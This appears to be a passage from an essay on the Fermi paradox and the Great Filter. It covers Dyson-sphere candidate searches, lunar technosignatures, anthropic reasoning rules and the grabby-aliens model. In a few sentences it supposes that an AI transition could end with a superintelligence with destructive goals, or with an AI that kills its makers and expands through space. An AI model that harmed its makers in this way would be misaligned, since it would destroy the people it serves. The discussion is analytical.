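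In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) then looked for individual candidates among about five million stars within 1,000 light years. They combined visible and near-infrared measurements with WISE data and kept the 320,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres. They compared each one with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by collectors that had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and captured at least a tenth of the star's light. About 11,000 stars matched a model to within roughly 20 per cent in brightness.

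The next steps removed natural objects that could be mistaken for alien technology. A neural network rejected stars in dusty nebulae, and further tests rejected probable double stars and very young stars, which often have warm dust around them. Requiring a clearer infrared signal left 368 candidates. Visual inspection showed that 328 of these were blended with another source, 29 had irregular images and four lay in nebulae. The remaining seven, labelled A to G, had no obvious fault. All were M dwarfs, stars smaller and cooler than the Sun.

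Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, studied the stars themselves and three similar objects, H, I and J, whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original list. They were ordinary M dwarfs in mass, size and surface gravity, and their spectra showed none of the usual signs of youth. This made a natural disc of warm dust less likely, but the infrared light could still have come from something behind the star.

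Such a mistake was easy to make because the WISE images blur together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres, and within about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources near A, B and G. They suggested that the cause was distant galaxies, each with a growing black hole behind so much dust that the galaxy is faint in visible light and bright in the mid-infrared. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) reported sharper radio images of the source near G, which showed that it is the core of a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

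Two studies from July 2026 cover the rest. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked whether the infrared light was centred on each star and searched deeper archive images for hidden neighbours. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, which takes much sharper infrared images.

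| Candidate | Evidence that a background galaxy causes the infrared excess |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy just over 5 arcseconds away |
| B and C | Strong: the infrared light is off-centre and coincides with a faint object beside the star |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source almost coincides with the star |
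| F, H and J | Marginal |
| I | No obvious sign so far |

The Webb result is decisive for D and E. Collectors at the modelled temperatures would orbit so close to these stars that Webb's images would show a single point of light. The images show a separate galaxy in each case, and at 10 micrometres the star supplied only about 10 per cent of the light for D and 20 per cent for E. The result also weakens the case for I, because D, like I, had shown no obvious sign of a neighbour in the archive study.

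Suazo and colleagues had estimated the risk of such coincidences and thought it small. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star was about 1.2 in 100,000. They applied this chance to about 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But Zackrisson and colleagues explain that WISE probably detected some of these stars at those wavelengths only because a galaxy behind them had added to their infrared light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. This is too high, since other steps would have caught many of the galaxies, but it shows that seven false alarms should not have been a surprise.

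No candidate now offers good evidence for a Dyson sphere, but one could still exist among the five million stars. The search rejected any star whose brightness varied strongly, which could exclude a swarm with very large collectors. Any of the 328 blended stars might also have waste heat of its own. The search had little chance of finding swarms that capture only 1 per cent of a star's light, so it would probably miss a digital civilisation that used no more than that.

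### Artefacts in the Solar System

Existing instruments could detect machines near Earth that are far smaller than a Dyson sphere. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed most of the Moon since 2009, at best at about half a metre per pixel. The Apollo landing stages are visible at that resolution, but a ten-kilogram probe of the kind Ivliev describes could fit inside one pixel. Nobody has inspected every image closely, and a buried object would not appear in them.

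Astronomers have searched other places less thoroughly. In the early 1980s Robert Freitas and the astronomer Francisco Valdes photographed the Earth–Moon Lagrange points, where gravity lets an object hold its position with little fuel, and found nothing artificial. Their telescopes would have missed anything small or dark. Astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids, but spacecraft have taken close pictures of only about twenty.

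In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery suggests looking for traces of nuclear reactors on the Moon. Ellery thinks that signs of mining on an asteroid would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes, and that the Moon would be the better place for a probe to build its factories. A probe might power them with simple reactors made from lunar materials, similar to Britain's early Magnox reactors. Fission leaves products that decay into neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an unusual ratio of either to thorium-232 in the lunar soil could reveal a reactor long after it had crumbled.

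Isotopes can preserve evidence of a nuclear reactor for billions of years. In 1972 physicists identified the remains of a natural reactor, about two billion years old, at Oklo in Gabon from the unusual uranium it had left behind. Because that reactor formed naturally, an unusual isotope ratio would not prove that anyone had built one. A reactor on the Moon would affect only its surroundings, and the Apollo astronauts collected rock from just six sites, so their samples could have missed it.

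More speculatively, Ellery proposes that a probe might leave a gift in return for the resources it took. It could bury the gift, perhaps a universal constructor, on the Moon with asteroid material as a marker, so that only a civilisation with enough technology could find it. Only senders with a particular sense of fairness would do this, so finding no gifts would be weak evidence that no probes had come. The isotope test is more useful because it does not depend on what the visitors wanted.

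### How the results bear on each fate

A failed search is evidence against a fate only if that fate would probably have produced something the search could find. The table applies this test to the outcomes writers expect from an AI transition.

| Fate | Signature it predicts | Search that bears on it | How strongly the null result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | A short period of radio signals, then nothing unless the machines survive | Radio surveys | Hardly at all, since silence is what this fate predicts |
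| Lock-in | None of its own, because the signature depends on which values the civilisation fixed | Any of them | Only against lock-in that commits a civilisation to visible growth |
| Digital life at home | Waste heat from a single star | Project Hephaistos and earlier infrared surveys | Moderately against swarms that catch a tenth or more of a star's light being common nearby, and very little against smaller ones |
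| Undetectable survival | At most small probes or faint local traces | Images of the Moon and asteroids, and tests of lunar soil | Very weakly, because the searches have covered so little |
| Loud expansion | Galaxies that glow in the infrared, or obvious activity in the Solar System | G-HAT and Lacki's search for cold, shrouded galaxies | Strongly against civilisations that take nearly all of a galaxy's starlight, but weakly against those that take less than half |

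## What the silence implies about our own chances

None of these searches shows whether humanity has already passed the hardest steps towards spreading to other stars. If most of the Great Filter lies ahead, almost every civilisation at our stage fails to spread, and we have no reason to expect to be an exception. For that reason, Bostrom hoped in *Where Are They?* (2008) that space probes would find Mars completely lifeless.

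### Why life on Mars would be bad news

If life began separately on Mars and Earth, it began twice around one star, and so probably millions of times across the Galaxy. The main part of the filter would then have to come after the origin of life, either later in Earth's history or ahead of us. Finding more complex organisms on Mars would rule out more of the past steps.

Suppose the whole filter is a single step and five places for it seem equally likely: the origin of life, complex cells, animals, technological intelligence, and something ahead of humanity. The chance that it lies ahead is 20 per cent. Finding microbes with a separate origin on Mars would raise this to 25 per cent, complex cells to 33 per cent, and the fossil of an animal to 50 per cent. Bostrom thinks a fossil resembling a vertebrate would make a filter ahead very probable. That conclusion requires giving less weight to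 the step from animals to technology. If that step seemed only a tenth as likely to be the filter as something ahead of us, the animal fossil would raise the chance to 91 per cent.

A lifeless Mars would be much weaker evidence in the other direction. Life might start easily and still have only a one in ten chance of leaving traces on a small planet that dried out early. In that case a lifeless Mars would lower the original 20 per cent only to 19.6 per cent. Martian life related to ours would also mean little, because impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, so life on both planets could have a single origin.

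Bostrom's list of dangers that might lie ahead includes a superintelligence with destructive goals and a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime. A danger explains the silence only if it stops virtually every civilisation for good. He doubts that asteroid strikes are the filter because some civilisations would escape them by luck. His best candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always ruins those that do. AI may fit that description, but it would not explain the silence if it outlived its makers and expanded through space.

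### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Bostrom's argument relies on what we might find on other planets, while a more contentious one relies on the fact that we exist. That fact favours one hypothesis over another only if we adopt a further rule. The two main rules are the ones introduced earlier with the coin toss. The self-sampling assumption weights each hypothesis by the share of observers in our situation within some chosen group, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation.

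Suppose that an early filter (one behind us) and a late filter seem equally likely beforehand. With an early filter, one civilisation reaches our stage and later spreads through space. With a late filter, a thousand civilisations of the same size reach our stage and one of them later spreads. Self-indication gives

P(late) = (0.5 × 1,000) / (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1) = 1,000/1,001 ≈ 99.9%

Under self-sampling, the answer depends on the reference class. In the table, each civilisation at our stage counts as one unit of population. The one that spreads goes on to add a million units, and each planet with big-brained animals adds one.

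| Rule and reference class | Our stage, if the filter is early | Our stage, if the filter is late | Probability of a late filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Self-sampling, civilisations at our stage only | 1 of 1 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Self-sampling, with the descendants of the civilisation that spreads | 1 of 1,000,001 | 1,000 of 1,001,000 | 99.9% |
| Self-sampling, with animals, if the early filter is the origin of life | 1 of 2 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 50% |
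| Self-sampling, with animals, if the early filter is the step from animals to technology | 1 of 1,001 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 99.8% |

These results match a general point Grace makes in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, a summary of her thesis. Self-sampling changes the estimated size of a filter step only if the reference class includes observers on both sides of it. There is no agreed way to choose the class.

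The result in the third row of the table also depends on the kind of late filter, because it assumes that the 999 failures leave few observers behind. If those civilisations instead stayed at home as digital societies with a million times their former population, only about one observer in a million would be at our stage under either hypothesis, and the probability of a late filter would return to 50 per cent.

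### The self-indication doomsday argument

Grace set out the case for a late filter in 2010, in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*. She imagined three planets, three stages of life and three equally likely positions for the filter. Wherever the filter is, one planet completes all three stages.

| Position of the filter | Planets reaching each stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
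| Before the middle stage | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Before the last stage | 3, 3, 1 | 7 |

Under self-indication, we first weight the three cases by their total numbers of observers, 3:5:7. We then multiply each weight by the fraction of observers who are at our own stage, the middle one, which is 1/3, 1/5 and 3/7 respectively. The weights become 1:1:3, so the filter has a 3/5 chance of lying ahead of us. With a realistic number of planets, the weight on a filter ahead would be enormous.

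In *Very Bad News*, Hanson accepted the argument and wrote that he had drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival and become far keener on improving refuges. He had already adopted self-indication, which is appealing partly because it blocks an older doomsday argument. That argument applies self-sampling to everyone who will ever live. In a growing population that suddenly ends, most people live near the end, so we probably do too.

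Grace explains in *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* why self-indication doesn't offer the same protection here. If k people have lived so far and T will live in total, self-sampling gives each hypothesis a weight of k/T, and self-indication multiplies it by T, which leaves k. We know roughly how many humans have lived, so k is the same for every hypothesis and the two effects cancel. But we don't know how many civilisations have reached our stage, so for the Great Filter k differs between hypotheses, and those with more civilisations at our stage gain weight.

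*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the filter depend on time, which Grace's diagram leaves out. This matters a great deal if Annis was right that civilisations have only recently become possible in large numbers. There could then be a thousand civilisations at our stage with no filter ahead of them, and none would have reached us yet because they haven't had time. Self-indication would favour that hypothesis as much as it favours a late filter.

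A civilisation that spread through space could run simulations containing far more people with our experiences than ever lived on real planets. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses this possibility against Grace's conclusion. Self-indication would then favour a universe in which some civilisation gets through the filter and we are probably among its simulations. Our future might still be short, because a simulation of early history might not run for long.

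Counting observers also fails in an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many observers at our stage whether civilisations are common or rare. An answer then requires comparing the density of such observers in some large finite region.

Lacki (2023), in *The Noonday argument*, rejects this use of our position altogether. He argues that facts about who or where an observer is do not directly constrain theories about the physical world. On his account, an outsider looking at humanity could sometimes use doomsday reasoning, but we cannot apply it to ourselves or use our existence to infer a limit on the number of alien civilisations.

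### Why loud civilisations would explain our early date

Hanson and colleagues start instead from the observation that we seem to have appeared very early. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as Earth is a trillion times as likely to produce a civilisation. The smallest stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun. If their planets are habitable, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, a model with six hard steps puts humanity among the earliest 11 per cent of civilisations.

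Loud civilisations would remove the puzzle by setting a deadline for new civilisations to appear. If loud ones will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising, any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared before then. This explanation holds whatever kind of life or planet produces civilisations.

Hanson and colleagues call such civilisations "grabby". They assume that the chance of one having begun in a given region by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, until another's frontier arrives and the chance of a new one drops to zero. The model has three parameters:

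- The power n comes from the number of hard steps. They take 6 as a middle value and 3 to 12 as plausible.
- The timescale k comes from treating humanity's date as a typical date for a loud civilisation to begin. We need not become loud for this to work, just as you can judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump without jumping.
- The speed of expansion, s, comes from the fact that we see no regions that loud civilisations have altered.

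Seeing no other civilisations suggests that any expanding ones move fast, because fast expanders arrive soon after they first become visible. If a civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light, its frontier arrives a billion years after its first light does, ignoring the expansion of space. At 90 per cent of light speed the gap is 110 million years, and at 99 per cent it is 10 million. Slow expanders would be visible for a long time before they arrived, and their territory would usually look far larger than the full Moon. Fast expanders already occupy most of the places from which they could be seen, and no new civilisation arises there to see them.

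The model fits badly if s is below about a third of the speed of light. With higher speeds, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and we would meet one in 200 million to two billion years. An empty sky is therefore much weaker evidence against fast expansion than against slow expansion. (If loud civilisations change their territory only subtly, the speed could be lower, and astronomers might find faint circular borders in the sky.)

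### A limit on expansion after AI

The model also links the number of quiet civilisations to p, the chance that one of them turns loud. The higher p is, the fewer quiet civilisations there can be for each loud one. The table shows how low p must be, when n is 6, before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in each place. These limits do not depend on self-indication.

| Where we expect one other civilisation | Light-speed expansion, million-year lifetimes | Half of light speed, same lifetimes | Light-speed expansion, 10,000-year lifetimes |
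|---|---|---|---|
| Active anywhere on our past light cone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Existed at any time in our Galaxy's past | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now, as seen from Earth | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1 billion |

These limits apply only if we assume such neighbours exist. If there are none, p could be much higher. In a Twitter poll by one of the paper's authors, the median answer gave humanity about a 40 per cent chance of becoming grabby. If civilisations in general had that chance, the expected number of other civilisations in our Galaxy's entire past would be only about 1/4,000. Hanson and colleagues conclude that optimism about humanity's future conflicts with optimism about finding aliens.

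Suppose that no civilisation becomes loud without advanced AI. Then

p = a × e

where a is the chance that a quiet civilisation completes an AI transition and e is the chance that the transition ends in loud expansion. If everyone builds advanced AI, a is 1, and expecting another civilisation in our Galaxy's past requires e to be below 1 in 10,000. If only one civilisation in a hundred builds it, e could be as high as 1 in 100. The claim that AI is universal therefore makes the limit on its outcomes stricter.

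This reading of the limit assumes the rest of the model, in which loud expansion begins within about ten million years of a civilisation's birth, is permanent and obvious to observers, and leaves newcomers no chance. Ivliev's small, dormant probes would not count as loud expansion. The limit also applies to an average, so a few civilisations might be almost certain to expand while all the others never do.

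e measures the chance that a civilisation or its AI expands, which is different from the chance that the civilisation survives its AI. It would include an AI that killed its makers and spread, but not a civilisation that lived happily at home for a billion years. A low e would mean that expansion is rare, whether because of death, lock-in or contentment.

### How self-indication lowers the estimate

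Kipping's model of a filling universe omits hard steps but raises similar questions. Kipping shows that, under self-sampling, our existence alone is almost no evidence about how much of the universe has been filled. Even if waves had filled 99.999 per cent of an infinite universe, observers would still live in the gaps, and all of them would find their own region untouched.

Self-indication does favour some launch rates over others. Kipping assumes that observers appear in proportion to the rate λ at which waves begin, and only in regions that no wave has reached. Their number is then proportional to

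λ × exp(−Bλ)

where B is a constant that depends on the speed of the waves and the time available. This is greatest when Bλ equals 1, which means that waves have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. A rate ten times lower would give about a quarter as many observers, and a rate ten times higher only about one in 800 as many.

Kipping takes this as tentative support for the waves. Without them, self-indication would favour a universe crowded with civilisations, and the silence would be hard to explain. He adds that something else could be keeping observers rare.

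His formula holds fixed the share of civilisations that start a wave. If that share, p, can vary, a launch rate of λ implies λ/p civilisations, and the number of observers is proportional to (λ/p) × exp(−Bλ). The launch rate that maximises this number stays the same, but universes with a lower p get more weight. If p is equally likely beforehand to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the plausible launch rates are the same for each, the probabilities under self-indication are about 0.01, 1 and 99 per cent. This is Grace's conclusion in a universe where expansion does happen. There are enough launches to fill much of space, but each civilisation has very little chance of making one.

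Kipping also describes the launch rate as fine-tuned, because it must be at most about 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years for us to exist. He compares this with the cosmological constant, a measure of the energy of empty space, which is some 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple quantum estimate. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg predicted roughly how large that constant could be, given that observers exist.

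The comparison is suggestive but weak, as Kipping partly concedes when he notes that the launch rate is not a fundamental constant. Physicists expected a large cosmological constant because of a calculation, but nobody has a calculation that predicts frequent launches. A rate of 10⁻²⁰ needs no special explanation if a launch requires, for example, five steps in a row that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance.

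In related work, Kipping and Geraint Lewis argue that the universe is more likely to be nearly empty or nearly full of civilisations than finely balanced between the two. Their reasoning doesn't apply directly here, because a universe full of waves would contain hardly any observers like us.

### A replication under different assumptions

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook (2022) tested how far such results depend on the rule. Cook built a model with eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, and the speed and frequency of loud expansion, and updated it on when we appeared, our kind of planet and the absence of visible loud civilisations. The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe, for three starting assumptions about how hard the path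 to civilisation is.

| Rule | Optimistic start | Middle start | Pessimistic start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Self-sampling, only civilisations that are not loud | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Self-sampling, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

Cook's answer depends far more on the choice of rule than on the starting point. Under self-indication, he is almost certain that many loud civilisations will arise within humanity's future reach. Under self-sampling with the middle starting point, he is about 85 per cent confident that none will.

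The self-sampling result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who in Cook's view used the same reference class without stating it. Our early date would be unsurprising if either loud civilisations impose a deadline or planets around small, long-lived stars cannot produce civilisations. Cook's calculation favours the second explanation. A deadline appears in only a small part of the range he considered, and even with one, longer-lived planets produce far more civilisations than planets like Earth. Hanson published a reply, and Cook has since conceded that his starting beliefs about the number of hard steps were naive.

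Self-indication leads Cook to expect loud civilisations in our future whether or not planets around red dwarfs can support advanced life. Self-sampling leads him to expect the same if they can, so this part of the dispute depends on astronomy as well as philosophy.

Cook also finds that self-indication lowers the estimated share of civilisations that turn loud, an effect he notes Jay Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord had already found. In the simulated universe that best fits our observations, about 2.5 per cent turn loud. That figure is a poor guide to humanity's chances, because Cook's model excludes any share below 1 per cent, including the 1 in 10,000 needed to expect another civilisation in our Galaxy's past.

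### Conclusions that survive a change of rule

Grace thinks we can act without settling the dispute. In her thesis she also considers full non-indexical conditioning, which weights a hypothesis by the chance that somebody has exactly your experiences. She finds that this rule, self-indication and self-sampling all broadly increase the expected size of the filter ahead. The worked example supports only a weaker claim, since two of its reference classes leave the odds at 50 per cent. Cook's results weaken the claim further, because under self-sampling we are probably alone, which puts more of the filter in the past.

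| Conclusion | Under self-indication | Under self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| If civilisations are common, few turn loud | Yes | Yes, if observers could live to see loud ones |
| Most of the filter lies ahead | Yes, unless civilisations are all recent or we are in a simulation | Depends on the reference class |
| Loud civilisations will arise within our future reach | Almost certainly | Probably not, unless red dwarfs have suitable planets |
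| Separate life on Mars would be bad news | Hardly, because a late filter already seems nearly certain | Yes |

The trade-off between common civilisations and frequent expansion is the most robust result. It weakens only for very fast expanders that stop new observers from arising, since nobody would be left to notice them. We can't infer from it whether civilisations are rare or rarely expand, so someone who thinks civilisations are extremely rare can accept it and still expect humanity's AI transition to end in expansion.

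Under the self-indication assumption, ordinary evidence can hardly restore the hope that the filter is early. If the odds favour a late filter by 1,000 to 1, we would need to observe something a thousand times more likely under an early filter than under a late one just to return to even odds. Good results from AI safety tests would be far too weak, because a civilisation that later failed could easily have had them too.

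Yet the same pessimism may matter little when we decide what to do. Suppose a choice has lasting effects only if our civilisation spreads. As p falls, the number of civilisations in our position rises as 1/p, but the choice has lasting effects for only a fraction p of them. The two factors cancel, so a universe with a tiny p deserves no more weight in the decision than one with a large p. Cook reaches a similar result for people who want the greatest total well-being. In his best example, they should act as if they lived in a universe where about 90 per cent of civilisations turn loud.
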